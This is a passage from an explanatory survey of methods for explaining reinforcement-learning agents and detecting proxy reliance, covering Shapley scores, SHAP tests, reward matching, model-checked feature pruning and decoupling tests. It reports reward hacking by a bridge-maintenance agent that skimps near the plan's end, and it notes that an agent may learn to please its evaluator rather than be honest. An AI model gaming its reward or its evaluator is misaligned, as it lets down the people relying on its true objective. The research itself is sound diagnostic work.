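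A feature's score can also be negative even when the feature is useful to the agent overall. In a small grid world, the agent should go east from one cell and north from all the others. In one of the cells where north is correct, an agent given only the vertical coordinate cannot tell whether it is in the cell where it should go east. It then goes the wrong way more often than it would with neither coordinate, and its expected return falls from 6.83 to 6.5. For the return in that cell, the vertical coordinate scores about −0.17 and the horizontal coordinate about 0.33.

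Beechey and colleagues prove that with consistent draws, each feature's behaviour and prediction scores both average exactly 0 over everything the agent does, so these averages can't be used to compare features. At the junction, for example, C raises the probability of going by 0.25 at green and lowers it by 0.25 at red. Outcome scores don't cancel this way, but it is not yet clear how to interpret their average.

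It is easy to read too much into even the scores for a single state. In an earlier paper, Beechey and colleagues accidentally swapped the contributions of the taxi's two coordinates and interpreted the result. Their correction describes that interpretation as "not entirely incorrect", so plausibility is evidently a poor check on an explanation. They recommend treating the scores as hypotheses. In their Minesweeper example, where the player opens squares and has to avoid mines, unopened squares with mines had negative outcome scores. This suggested that seeing those squares unopened made the agent more likely to open them. Separately calculated behaviour scores supported this, but the outcome scores alone did not guarantee it.

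### The cost, and FastSVERL

An exact Shapley calculation needs v(S) for every set S of features, and n features form 2ⁿ sets. The junction's 2 features form 4 sets, the 16 squares of a small Minesweeper board form 65,536, and 36 features form about 69 billion. Each v(S) is also an average over many states.

Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, replace most of this work with neural networks. Their method, FastSVERL, handles behaviour in two steps. The first network receives observations with a random set of features blanked out, and learns to output the action probability that the agent had with the full observation. Observations with different action probabilities often look identical after blanking, so training pushes the network's output towards the average of those probabilities, which is the value that consistent draws would give.

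The second network takes an observation and outputs a score for each of the observation's features. Training repeatedly picks a random set of features, S, and adjusts the network so that their scores add up to v(S) − v(none). A final correction spreads any remaining error in the total equally over all the features. Once trained, the network can explain a new observation in a single pass.

Scoring how much the return depends on a feature requires an additional network, because each pair of a state and a feature set defines its own learning problem. This single network estimates the return for all such pairs.

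Beechey and Şimşek checked the accuracy on a version of Mastermind, a code-breaking game, with 8 features and 53 states, where they could calculate the exact values. The mean squared error fell below 0.01 for the action probabilities, the returns and the final outcome scores. Errors in the earlier networks made the later ones less accurate. A mean squared error of 0.01 would correspond to a typical error of 0.1, which is considerable compared with a score of 0.25, though 0.01 is only an upper limit.

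In a grid world with adjustable size, FastSVERL needed more training as the number of states grew, but adding features while keeping the number of states fixed made little difference. So FastSVERL largely avoids the exponential growth in computation, at least in this environment. In larger versions of Mastermind, with 24 to 36 features and up to hundreds of billions of states, the amount of training stayed about the same. This may be because a trained agent visits only a small share of those states.

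The results on large games show that training converges reliably, but they don't show that the scores are correct, because nobody can calculate the exact values for games of that size. A low error in the second network means only that its output is close to the first network's. In one position, the most recent guesses had high scores, while the unused rows and an early guess that had become redundant had scores near 0. This is the pattern one would hope for, but it is a single example.

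An auditor may have only old records of an agent's behaviour, including some from earlier in its training. Beechey and Şimşek tested this case by giving more weight to recorded actions that the final agent would be likely to take. This reduced the error compared with using the records unchanged, but fresh data from the final agent worked better. They also updated the explanations while an agent was still learning. When the agent's behaviour changed quickly, errors rose sharply with one or two updates to the explanation networks per agent update, but stayed relatively low with ten or fifty.

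A later variant in the same paper drops the first network. Each time it needs v(S), it uses a single randomly drawn past observation that exactly matches the known features. The resulting estimates are noisy, but the noise averages out during training. In the small Mastermind game, this variant halved the total training and was about as accurate as training on exact values of v(S). Exact matches are easy to find in a board game but very hard to find among camera images.

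FastSVERL makes the calculation faster without changing what it measures. At the junction, it would learn to give L and C 0.25 each.

### Whether importance for actions tracks return

Most applications of Shapley values to trained agents score actions, since this takes less computation than scoring returns. Whether the features that matter for actions also matter for return is partly an empirical question. *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning* (Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues, 2024) tested this with SHAP, a widely used package for approximating Shapley values. The version it used, KernelSHAP, samples sets of features and fills in the withheld ones with values drawn from past observations, regardless of the values of the features it kept. It then fits a weighted linear model whose coefficients are the scores.

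They trained agents on six control tasks. In one, the agent lands a spacecraft, and in the others it moves a simulated body such as a swimmer, a one-legged hopper or a four-legged "ant". Each action has two to eight dimensions, such as the forces on different joints. They gave each feature one importance score by averaging its absolute SHAP values over 1,000 observations, adjusting for how much each action dimension normally varies, and averaging over the dimensions.

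They then "blinded" the agent to one feature at a time by fixing it at its average, and measured the return over 100 episodes. If importance for actions tracks importance for return, blinding the agent to high-scoring features should lower the return most, which gives a correlation close to −1:

| Task | Number of features | Correlation between importance and return when blinded |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 8 | −0.91 |
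| LunarLander | 8 | −0.83 |
| Walker2d | 17 | −0.69 |
| Ant | 27 | −0.56 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | −0.53 |
| Hopper | 11 | −0.04 |

The scores were informative in five of the six tasks. But a correlation of −0.53 accounts for only 28% of the variation in return, and many features with low scores mattered more than features with higher ones. Each of the strongest correlations is also based on only eight features.

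In Hopper, the scores were useless as a guide to return, because blinding the agent to any one feature made return collapse by almost the same amount. To test whether the task requires every feature, Engelhardt and colleagues trained new agents, each without one of the features. Most of these agents reached a return of around 3,000 or more, compared with 3,660 for the original. The loss was larger only when the missing feature was the torso angle, the thigh angle or the foot's rotation speed. The original agent therefore depended on every feature even though the task does not require them all. Retraining without a feature is the relevant test for a developer who wants to remove a sensor, while blinding the existing agent is the relevant test for an operator whose sensor might fail.

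When a low-scoring feature caused a large loss in any task, recordings showed the agent falling over or reaching a position that ended the episode. The average change in action can be small even when it includes the one movement that makes a robot fall. Engelhardt and colleagues suspect that the problem is more likely in unstable environments and that SHAP's inability to handle interactions between features may contribute, but they leave the cause to future research. Having too few past observations is unlikely to be the cause, because they used 1,000 and even five gave tolerable errors in a separate experiment.

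SHAP and the blinding test also differ in both what they measure and how they remove features. SHAP measures changes in action under overall draws, while the blinding test measures changes in return with a feature fixed for the whole episode. Engelhardt and colleagues note that SHAP values could be calculated directly for the return, but they did not do this because of the computation required. SVERL's outcome scores use the return, but features are withheld in only one state at a time. A hopper might recover from one step without its torso angle but fall if the sensor fails permanently, so these scores might not have predicted the collapse either.

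Two further results show the limits of a single score. When Engelhardt and colleagues hid several features together that had seemed harmless to hide individually, performance often broke down completely, so it is unsafe to discard all low-scoring features at once. When they hid the angle of the swimmer's front tip, some episodes went very well and in others the swimmer came to a standstill, a split that the average return hides. The agent could still observe how fast the tip was turning, but at the turning points it had to guess which side the tip was on.

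### Matching rewards instead of actions

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* that explanations should not focus on actions. Many methods for explaining image-based agents use what they call action matching, which finds the parts of the image that the agent needs to act as it did. But an agent learns to earn rewards, and its exact actions are only a means to them. If it avoids an oncoming car equally well by steering left by 0.12 or 0.15, the details that determine the exact value are a distraction. Action matching would also give the same explanation for an agent that moves right to catch one ball and an agent that moves right to avoid another, although their reasons differ.

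Yang and colleagues' alternative is to find the parts of the picture that the agent needs to get the same reward. A network produces a mask that gives each pixel a weight between 0 and 1, and the trained agent acts on the masked picture. The mask should hide as much of the picture as possible while keeping the reward close to what the agent gets with the full picture. Ordinary training methods don't work here, because the environment returns only the reward, not how a small change in action would alter it. They therefore train the network by reinforcement learning too, rewarding it for keeping the agent's reward unchanged. Each training episode lasts a single step, so that the comparison always starts from the same picture.

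On three Atari games, reward matching did about as well as the best action-matching method. When the agent saw only the masked picture, its average return with reward matching was 2,802 in Enduro, 2,561 in Seaquest and 738 in Space Invaders, compared with 2,755, 2,357 and 740 with action matching. Two other common methods did much worse. These results show that reward matching works, but they don't clearly show that it is better than the best action-matching method.

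The more revealing test used Duckietown, a driving simulator that rewards the agent for speed and for keeping to the right side of the lane. Action matching highlighted the white lines on both sides of the road and the yellow line in the middle. Reward matching highlighted only the right white line, or the left one when no other line was visible. When Yang and colleagues removed the lines one at a time, the agent drove about as well without the yellow line and slightly worse without the left white line, but its return fell sharply without the right white line. This supported the reward-based explanation of what the agent needs to drive well.

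To test whether the training method caused the difference, they also used reinforcement learning to train a mask to match actions. The yellow line reappeared, so the difference came from the choice of target. Masked pictures also reproduced the agent's actions less closely on roads without a yellow line and more closely on roads with extra yellow lines. They conclude that the yellow line helps locate the agent precisely enough to reproduce its exact steering, and describe the attention to it as a kind of overfitting.

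This criticism of action matching seems too harsh. If the yellow line helps to reproduce the steering, it may well influence the steering, even if it has no effect on the reward. Yang and colleagues also trained an agent on roads with no yellow line, and action matching still highlighted the line. They take this as proof that the highlighting is irrelevant, because the agent had learned to drive without the line. But an agent can react to something it never met in training, so the line may still have affected its steering.

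They concede that action matching helps people predict an agent's actions, and suggest using it alongside reward matching. They compare the features found by reward matching to a "safety boundary" that preserves the agent's expected performance. In the road-sign example, the sign at the first junction likewise determines the turn without affecting the return.

Matching rewards over a single step can miss harm that comes later, as when a hopper starts to lose its balance and falls several steps afterwards. Yang and colleagues also describe a version that compares rewards over several steps. With ten steps, the mask in Duckietown still highlighted the white lines, but further down the road.

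Both versions use the training reward in the situations the agent meets. For the junction agent that reads C, covering the light changes neither its action nor its reward, so the mask would cover the light and leave the car ahead visible. This correctly identifies what the agent needs to earn a perfect return in training, but doesn't show that the car ahead is the wrong thing to rely on.

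## Scoring features against the intended objective

The scores in the previous section measure how much a feature matters for the agent's behavior and for the reward it collects, but the designers may want something else. To score features against the intended objective, they have to write that objective in a form a computer can evaluate and keep it separate from the training reward. Otherwise any flaw in the reward carries over into the scores.

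### Ways to write the objective

Designers can train the agent on one reward and, after training, score its behaviour with a second, for example by subtracting 1 for every red light it runs. The totals are easy to average and compare, but a gain in one respect can cancel a loss in another.

Another option is a set of tests, each pairing a situation with the acceptable actions. At the junction, four tests cover every combination of the light L and the car ahead C. On real roads, the tests cover only the situations somebody thought of, but they don't need a simulator, because we can just present each situation to the agent and record its action.

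The third option is a property in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) is a common version for uncertain environments. In PCTL, the query P=?(◇≤200 empty) gives the probability that a store becomes empty within 200 steps. The diamond means "eventually". Another operator, "until", requires one condition to hold at every step until another comes true.

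Checking a specific property, such as whether an agent ever enters a junction at red, can reveal a problem that its average accuracy hides. In the invented road log, the junction agent decides correctly in 185 of 200 cases (92.5%) and enters at red in 5 (2.5%). If its decisions are independent, the probability that it enters at red at least once in 40 junctions is 1 − 0.975⁴⁰, or about 64%.

*COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) used properties to check an agent that orders platelets for a simulated blood bank. Platelets keep for only a few days, so the bank can run out of them or have to throw old ones away. The training reward combined these two problems into one penalty, in which a missing unit counted five times as much as an expired one. Gross measured two properties separately and found that, within 200 steps, the trained agent had a 2.9% chance of running out completely and a 1.1% chance of filling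 the store to capacity. A third property, written with the "until" operator, gave a 1.5% chance that the stock would stay at five units or more until it suddenly ran out. About half of the shortages would therefore come without a low-stock warning, which the average penalty could not show.

### The score and two ways to compute it

Once the objective is written down, a feature's importance score is a subtraction:

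score = intended outcome with the feature − intended outcome without it

A positive score means the feature helps the agent achieve the objective, and a negative score means the agent would do better without it. For an outcome to avoid, such as running out of platelets, the subtraction is reversed. Unlike Shapley values, this score can miss features that substitute for each other.

Permutation shuffles one feature's recorded values among the observations, which amounts to drawing each value from that feature's overall distribution. This changes only what the agent observes, not the actual state. If the shuffled value of L is green while the real light is red, an agent that goes has still run a red light.

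Pruning zeroes the weights that connect a feature to the first layer of the neural network. This is equivalent to fixing the feature at 0 at every step, so the result depends on what 0 stands for. Suppose the objective is only that the junction agent should not enter at red, and the agent receives C as 1 for "moves" and 0 for "stands". With C pruned, the agent waits at every light. It never enters at red, just as in training, so C scores 0. If the coding were reversed, the pruned agent would go at every light, and C would score 0.5. Permuting C gives a score of 0.25 with either coding.

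*Safety-Oriented Pruning and Interpretation of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) combines pruning with model checking, which calculates the probability of a property exactly instead of estimating it from sample runs. The method needs a model of the environment that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. Starting from the initial state, a program looks up the policy's action, adds every state that could follow, and repeats this until no new states appear. Because the policy fixes the action in each state, the result is a Markov chain, a set of states linked only by probabilities. The model checker Storm then calculates the probability of the property. To score a feature, the program prunes it, builds a new chain and recalculates the probability. It needs a new chain because the pruned agent may reach states that the original agent never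 visited.

In a collision-avoidance task, pruning a feature named x lowered the probability of avoiding a collision from 0.68 to 0.25, so x scored 0.43. In a taxi task, pruning one coordinate of the passenger's location left the probability of completing two jobs at 1. The agent can therefore complete both jobs without that coordinate, though it may still use it when available.

Gross used the same method on the platelet agent and scored every feature against both properties. The features included the number of units with one, two, three, four or five days of shelf life left:

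| Stock feature removed | Change in the chance of running out | Change in the chance of filling the store |
|---|---|---|
| Five days left (freshest) | +1,048%, to about 33% | −3% |
| Four days left | +883%, to about 29% | +22% |
| One day left (oldest) | A decrease of at most 30% | +37%, to about 1.4% |

The freshest stock matters most for avoiding a shortage but hardly matters for avoiding a full store, where the oldest stock matters most. A single importance ranking based on the cost would have blended these two results. The percentages also overstate the importance of the second column of changes, since a 37% increase adds only 0.4 percentage points to a very small risk.

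The exact calculation helps with such small risks. With 1,000 simulated runs per policy, a drop from 2.9% to 2% in the chance of running out would be hard to distinguish from noise.

However, an exact score can still be hard to interpret. Pruning the feature for the freshest stock makes the agent act as if there were none, so one would expect it to order more, yet it runs out ten times as often. The network may respond badly to combinations of inputs that did not occur in training. Removing the feature for pending orders had no effect on either property, and Gross suggests that the agent has learned to do without it. But each order arrives before the agent places the next one, so this feature may hold no new information when the agent chooses.

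### Why the score needs a required profile

At the junction, the intended outcome is the share of correct decisions on the training data. The policy that reads only C always decides correctly. If we shuffle C, the agent receives the wrong value and decides incorrectly half the time, so C scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Shuffling L changes nothing, so L scores 0. A reference policy that reads only the light also always decides correctly, but the scores are reversed. Under the "and" and "or" policies, each feature scores 0.25. These scores equal the Shapley values with overall draws.

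For the policy that reads C, the proxy therefore receives full credit. The calculation is correct, because in training the agent does achieve the intended outcome by using C. C would score 0.425 even on the road log, where it causes all 15 wrong decisions, because the agent is right 92.5% of the time with C and 50% of the time without it.

The fault can be found only by comparing the scores with a required profile, a statement of how much each feature should matter. At the junction, the profile is 0.5 for the light and 0 for the car, and only the policy that reads the light alone matches it. The profile has to include the 0 because the unsafe "or" policy would also meet a requirement that the light should matter.

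A required profile can come from the rules of the task, such as the law that drivers must obey traffic lights. Experts can supply one from their knowledge of how people do the task well. If a policy is already known to be right, scoring its features in the same way gives a profile. Sometimes the structure of the task is enough. For example, two interchangeable sensors or machines should get similar scores.

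Each of these can produce a faulty profile. The profile for the junction assumes the separate braking system. Without it, a careful agent should also watch the car ahead. Many junctions have two traffic lights that show the same colour, and a profile that names only one would rule out a good agent that reads the other. Experts can also misjudge what an agent needs, as the lower score of the pruned Boxing agent suggests. A reference policy is also limited because equally good policies may rely on different features. A mismatch is therefore a reason to investigate the agent, and sometimes the profile.

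### A profile for three bridges

Gross (2026), in a second paper titled *COOL-MC*, compared an agent with a profile that follows from the structure of the task. Each year, the agent decides how to maintain three bridges on a shared budget, over a period of 20 years. Inspectors rate each bridge from 0 (failed) to 9 (excellent). When one bridge is in poor condition and the other two are in good condition, the rating of the poor bridge should be the most important of the agent's seven features. Gross measured importance by the gradient, which is how strongly the network's output responds to a small change in a feature:

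| Bridge in poor condition | Most important feature | Rank of the poor bridge's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge 1 | Rating of bridge 1 | 1st |
| Bridge 2 | Rating of bridge 1 | 3rd |
| Bridge 3 | Year within the four-year budget cycle | 6th |

The agent meets the requirement only for bridge 1. Gross concludes that the agent is biased towards that bridge and suggests retraining with a network that treats all three bridges alike.

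The gradient may exaggerate the problem. An agent that always replaces bridge 3 once its rating falls to 3 or below would do exactly what is needed, but a change from 3 to 2 would not affect its decision, so the rating would rank low. Pruning each rating and calculating how much the risk of failure rises would be more convincing. One of Gross's results shows that the two measures can differ. When he replaced the exact rating of bridge 1, the highest-ranked of the three, with three coarse levels, the probability that any bridge fails stayed at about 3.5%. The policy responds strongly to this rating but does not need its exact value to keep the risk of failure at that level.

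The current year was the most important feature when averaged over all situations. A bridge needs the same care whatever the year, so a sensible profile would give the year little weight. Gross tested this by always giving the agent a year from the last four of the plan. The probability of failure rose from 3.55% to about 7.5%. He concludes that the agent saves on maintenance near the end of the plan because it is not penalized for a collapse after year 20, and he describes this as a form of reward hacking.

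The property that Gross uses has the same gap as the reward. It counts failures within the 20 years, so an agent that lets a bridge decay until it collapses in year 21 does well on both. He discovered the problem by altering the feature, not from the agent's result on the written objective. (The rates at which the bridges decay are invented, and the study covers a single trained agent, so the figures say little about real bridges.)

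### The previous dose in sepsis treatment

Gross also applied these methods to sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *ICU-Sepsis*, Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024) built the sepsis environment from the hospital records of about 17,000 patients. They divided each patient's stay into four-hour blocks and grouped the patients' conditions into 716 states. Each state has 47 features, such as age, blood pressure and recent doses, averaged over the patients in the group. In every block, the agent chooses one of five doses of fluid and one of five doses of vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. Its reward is 1 if the patient survives and 0 otherwise.

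In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (February 2026), Gross added a starting state, bringing the total to 717 states, and calculated that the best possible policy gives a survival probability of 0.8751 and the worst gives 0.633. He then trained a neural network to copy the optimal actions found by the model checker. Afterwards he trained it further by reinforcement learning, with a safety layer that replaced every suboptimal action with an optimal one. The finished policy reaches 0.8751 without the safety layer.

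Gross pruned the 47 features one at a time, recalculated the survival probability, and scored each feature by how far it fell. Removing the total dose of fluid in the previous four hours caused the largest fall. No score can exceed about 0.242, the difference between the full policy's 0.8751 and the worst possible policy's 0.633. Choudhary and colleagues report that an agent choosing at random achieves 0.78, so a score of about 0.1 means that the policy without the feature is no better than random choice. A score near 0.242 would mean that the policy without the feature chooses almost the most harmful treatments available.

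Permutation gave a similar ranking, with the previous dose as the most important feature in 93.4% of states. But Gross counted how often shuffling a feature changed the action, not how much it lowered survival. In this environment, a feature can change the action without changing anything for the patient. If doctors rarely chose a treatment in a given state, the records contain too little evidence about it, so Choudhary and colleagues give it the average effect of the treatments that doctors chose often. All 25 actions therefore have the same effect in a state with only one common treatment.

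Gross worries that the policy may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. Previous doses and the patient's condition are correlated in the records, and the policy might fail where they aren't. He presents this as a weakness that an optimal survival probability does not reveal.

But the policy is optimal in the model, which means it achieves the best possible survival probability. To do that, it must choose an optimal action in every state it can reach, and it can reach all 717. Its reliance on the previous dose therefore doesn't lower any patient's chance of survival in the model. If it does follow a simple dosing rule, that rule chooses an optimal treatment in every state.

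Survival inside the model can't show whether the worry about patients outside it is justified. The worry does have some basis. The network has received only a few hundred different observations, each an average over a group of patients. Most groups probably have a distinct average dose, so the network could be using the dose partly to identify the group. That would be much less reliable for a single patient, whose last dose may be well above or below the group's average.

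However, there is no agreed profile of feature importance that the policy violates. The previous dose may be a reasonable guide to the next one, since it reflects how ill the patient was and how much fluid they have already received. Gross states that medical interpretation is outside his expertise, and Choudhary and colleagues warn against using their environment to guide treatment. Doctors would have to say how much the previous dose ought to matter. Training a second policy on the same optimal actions without this feature would also help. If it also reached 0.8751, the reliance on the previous dose would be avoidable, and one could compare the two policies on individual patients' records.

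The study also uses survival as both the training reward and the scoring property, so the scores cannot reveal a difference between the two. Gross calculates other properties for the environment as a whole. For example, under any policy, patients have at most a 0.4667 chance of surviving without ever entering the quarter of states with the most severe organ failure. The study does not score the features against that property, but doing so might well change their ranking, as happened with the platelets.

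### Checking a learned reward

Sometimes the designers can't write the objective down, so they have a program learn a reward from examples of better and worse behaviour. The learned reward can depend on a proxy, just as a policy can. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) describes REVEALE, a method in which a person checks the features behind a learned reward and corrects them.

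In the main example, the training data shows a car stopping for people who cross the road with dogs. Dogs never appear alone. The intended reward is for stopping for people or dogs, but the data also fits a reward for stopping for people with dogs, as well as one for stopping for any object, including leaves. A car that follows the reward for people with dogs may not stop for a dog on its own.

REVEALE, a method by Mahmud and colleagues, starts from pairs of recorded journeys, with the better one of each pair marked. A program uses these rankings to estimate how probable each possible reward function is, and picks the most probable one. It then shows a human tester the reward in some situations from the training data, and how much each feature contributes to it. If the tester rejects this explanation, she can supply the correct contributions. If that is too difficult, the program shows the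 explanation from another probable reward function, and she picks the better of the two. The program then rules out the reward functions that conflict with her answers, or makes them less likely, and selects a new one. This continues until the reward passes all the checks.

The explanation for a dog with its owner already shows that "dog" contributes too little, so the tester doesn't have to imagine a dog alone on the road. This works even for a feature that never occurs in the training data, because a gradient measures how the reward would respond if the feature changed. Permutation can't do this, because if no recorded situation contains lava, shuffling the feature "lava" leaves every value at "no".

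The simplest case is a linear reward, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Its gradient is the list of weights, so a tester who supplies the correct gradient once has determined the whole reward. However, anyone able to do that could have written the reward herself. Asking the tester to choose between two explanations is more realistic. Each choice rules out half of the remaining reward functions on average, so seven choices eliminate about 99%. This assumes that the explanations vary at random, which Mahmud and colleagues acknowledge may not hold in practice.

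They tested the method in five small simulated tasks whose training data contained misleading correlations or left out something important. In WaterWorld, water is in fixed places during training and in other places in the test. DogWalk is the example with the dogs. LavaLand has lava only in the test. In AVNav, a car plans a route, and roads with good mobile reception also tend to have many accidents. CoinRush is similar to CoinRun, but coins and enemies have fixed colours in training and may have different colours in the test.

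The table shows the average true reward in the test environments when the program plans with the learned reward. The two middle columns use a tester's choices between pairs of explanations:

| Task | No feedback on explanations | Gradients | Gradients without signs | Planning with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaterWorld | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| DogWalk | −4.19 | −2.01 | −15.6 | −2.00 |
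| LavaLand | −7.72 | −2.50 | −5.50 | −2.50 |
| AVNav | −6.20 | −4.41 | −4.51 | −3.58 |
| CoinRush | 0.00 | 29.11 | 28.57 | 29.34 |

Feedback on gradients brought the reward close to the best possible in four of the five tasks and improved it in the fifth. More of the same training data did not have this effect. For linear rewards, the ordinary method's accuracy stopped improving at 128 journeys because further journeys contained nothing new about the unfamiliar situations.

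The column without signs gives the results for saliency maps, which show that dogs affect the reward but not whether they raise or lower it. In DogWalk, feedback on these maps led to a much worse result than no feedback. Many of the importance scores in earlier sections also measure only the size of an effect, which is enough to detect a proxy but not to correct a reward.

Some failures also don't show up in averages. In CoinRush, feedback on gradients gave an average of 29.11, but the worst case was 17.7. In DogWalk, the agent's average was almost optimal, but it still ran into a person or a dog in about 11% of cases.

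The tester in these experiments appears to have been a program that knew the true reward and could judge hundreds of explanations without error. People may find it much harder to compare two lists of contributions. Correcting the reward is also only part of the task, because a policy trained on a correct reward can still learn to follow a proxy, as the CoinRun agent did. In REVEALE's experiments, the agent instead plans directly with the learned reward in each new environment.

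*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) includes a user study of a robot that names a feature its learned reward leaves unclear, such as a nearby person or laptop, and asks for new demonstrations. The study compares these demonstrations with those that people give after watching the robot act, or without any feedback. It measures how well the robot then performs under the true reward, which tests whether ordinary users can turn an explanation into a useful correction.

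Other recent work examines the learned rewards used to train language models. *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) explains a highly rated response by finding training examples whose combined features resemble it. *RewardExplainer* (2026) tests proposed reasons for a reward by editing pairs of responses. It adds the proposed reason to the response with the lower reward and removes it from the one with the higher reward. The explanation is well supported if the lower reward rises and the higher one falls. A reason such as response length can pass both tests even if the designers never meant to reward it, so a person still has to compare the reason with the intended objective.

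## Separating correlated features to see which one the agent uses

A policy can follow a proxy even when its reward is correct, and watching it in its ordinary environment may never reveal this. A decoupling test puts the agent in situations where two features that were correlated in training no longer are, and records which one the agent follows.

### Why more of the same data does not help

Suppose an auditor knows that the junction agent reads either the light L or the car ahead C, and considers the two equally likely. She watches it go at green behind a moving car. The agent would certainly do this under either hypothesis, so her odds stay at 1 to 1 however many times she sees it. A single observation at a red light behind a moving car would settle the question.

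Training has the same problem. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a situation non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. Such situations never penalize an agent for optimizing the proxy, however many of them training includes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) applies a similar result to honesty. An agent trained on an evaluator's feedback may learn to predict the evaluator instead of being honest, even if the evaluator was always right during training.

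Causal confusion occurs when a policy relies on a feature that merely accompanies the real reason for an action. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, gives the example of a model that learns to drive by imitating a person. The training images show a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes, so the model learns to brake when the light is on. This works well on the recordings, but when the model drives by itself, the light stays off until the model brakes, so nothing prompts it to brake. The survey also describes experiments on three robot tasks in which programs that learned a reward from people's preferences still confused the causes of that reward after many comparisons.

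An agent's own habits can create the correlation. If it always picks up a key before it reaches a certain place, it will always have the key there, and it can learn to stop checking for it. *Breaking Habits* (2025) calls this policy confounding. More experience with the same habits can't correct this, because the agent never arrives without the key.

An intervention sets a feature's value directly, regardless of what normally determines it. At the junction, the light normally determines whether the car ahead moves. If a tester instructs the driver ahead to ignore the light, C no longer carries information about L, and the agent can't follow both when they disagree.

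### The junction with light and car independent

Suppose the tester sets the light and the car ahead by separate coin tosses, so all four combinations are equally common. The policy that reads only the car (C) is then right only when the car and the light agree, which is half the time. If the tester shuffles the values of C that the policy receives, it is still right half the time. The car's score for the intended objective therefore falls from 0.5 in training to 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

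The same calculation for all four policies that were perfect in training gives:

| Policy | Correct decisions | Score of L | Score of C | Situations it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads L only | 100% | 0.5 | 0 | None |
| Reads C only | 50% | 0 | 0 | Green, car stands; red, car moves |
| Goes only if the light is green and the car moves | 75% | 0.25 | 0 | Green, car stands |
| Goes if the light is green or the car moves | 75% | 0.25 | 0 | Red, car moves |

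C scores 0 in every row because a feature that is independent of the light can't help an agent obey it. Shuffling C still changes half the actions of the policy that reads only C. That policy relies on the car as much as before, even though this no longer helps it act correctly. An auditor therefore needs the score for actions as well as the score for the objective.

The "and" policy and the "or" policy again have identical scores and differ only in their individual errors. If a policy always acts the same way on the same observation, two trials are enough to tell all four policies apart, one at green behind a standing car and one at red behind a moving car.

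### ReCCoVER

Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *ReCCoVER*, developed a procedure for running such tests on agents with a few named features. It has four steps.

The program first finds critical states, where the agent's estimate of its future return is higher than in any state it could reach in one step. These states usually come just before a reward, such as when a taxi is about to drop off its passenger.

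The program then trains a single network to act on many subsets of the features, a technique from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). For each training episode, the program picks a random subset and sets all other features to 0. It also gives the network a list of 1s and 0s showing which features are present. The network learns a policy for each subset, which avoids training a separate network for each one.

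In the third step, the program takes each critical state and changes one feature, leaving the others as they were. With N features that can each take M values, there are N × M possible alterations. The program keeps only those that lead to unfamiliar states. If a state occurs n times in a record of the agent's behaviour, its novelty is 1/√n, or 1 if it never occurs. Gajcin and Dusparic required a novelty above 0.9, which excludes any state that occurred more than once, since 1/√2 is about 0.71.

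Finally, the program runs the original agent and the subset policies from each altered state for a few steps, and compares their returns.

This comparison is meant to show whether the agent failed because it was confused or because the task was impossible. If the alteration has moved the goal out of reach, every policy will fail, whichever features it uses. If one of the subset policies does much better than the agent, the task was possible, and a feature that this policy ignores probably misled the agent. However, if no subset policy has learned the task, a confused agent will look like a competent agent with an impossible task.

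In the taxi test, the agent observes its two coordinates, the passenger's location, the destination and a "passenger descriptor" that is normally correlated with the destination. Gajcin and Dusparic built a confused agent by randomising the destination feature during training, so only the descriptor was informative. ReCCoVER found 16 critical states and generated an average of 8.81 altered environments for each. It detected confusion in 4 states, one for each possible destination, where the taxi was about to drop off its passenger. When the destination changed but the descriptor did not, the confused agent failed and the policy without the descriptor succeeded. ReCCoVER flagged none of the pick-up states, where the destination doesn't matter yet.

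ReCCoVER detected no confusion in a new agent trained to use the destination and ignore the descriptor once the passenger was on board.

The traffic test closely resembles the junction test. A car approaches a traffic light behind another vehicle, and the confused agent follows that vehicle because the light feature was random during its training. There were 2 critical states, one at the light and one just before the goal, with an average of 14 altered environments each. ReCCoVER flagged the state at the light because the agent ran the red light when the vehicle ahead did, while the policy that ignored the vehicle's action stopped.

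Using that policy for the whole journey would be unsafe, since at a green light the agent has to know whether the vehicle ahead is moving. Gajcin and Dusparic therefore recommend using different features in different states. Their corrected agent ignores the vehicle's action only at a red light, and ReCCoVER found no confusion in it. But they also trained this agent with a vehicle that sometimes broke the rules, so the improvement may come from the more varied training rather than the choice of features. ReCCoVER also found only one critical state for this agent, so it had less to check.

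Gajcin and Dusparic call their work preliminary. They built the confused agents on purpose, so the tests show that ReCCoVER can find a known fault, but not how well it finds faults that arise in ordinary training. They searched only 4 of the 32 possible feature subsets in the taxi task and 3 of 64 in the traffic task, and both selections included the right one. They also manually checked the critical states and worked out where the agent should use different features.

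The choice of critical states seems questionable too. Expected return is low when a collision is imminent, so a search for peaks will tend to miss such dangerous states. The peaks also come from the agent's own estimates, which may follow a proxy, as the critic's did in CoinRun.

### Finding situations where the features disagree

With two features, it's obvious which situations to test. In a large environment, someone has to search for them, and later work has mostly automated this search to train better agents rather than explain existing ones.

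Abdel Sadek and colleagues search for situations with high regret, which is the best possible return minus the return the agent gets. Regret also distinguishes a confused agent from an impossible level, because if nobody can solve a level, the best possible return is low too and the regret is 0. ReCCoVER uses the best subset policy in place of the best possible return.

In one environment, a mouse has to reach a piece of cheese that is usually in the top left corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere in only 1% of training levels, ordinary training produced mice that went to the corner, while all the methods that trained more often on high-regret levels produced mice that went to the cheese. When the cheese was always in the corner, these methods could find levels with the cheese elsewhere only if they could edit the levels to move it.

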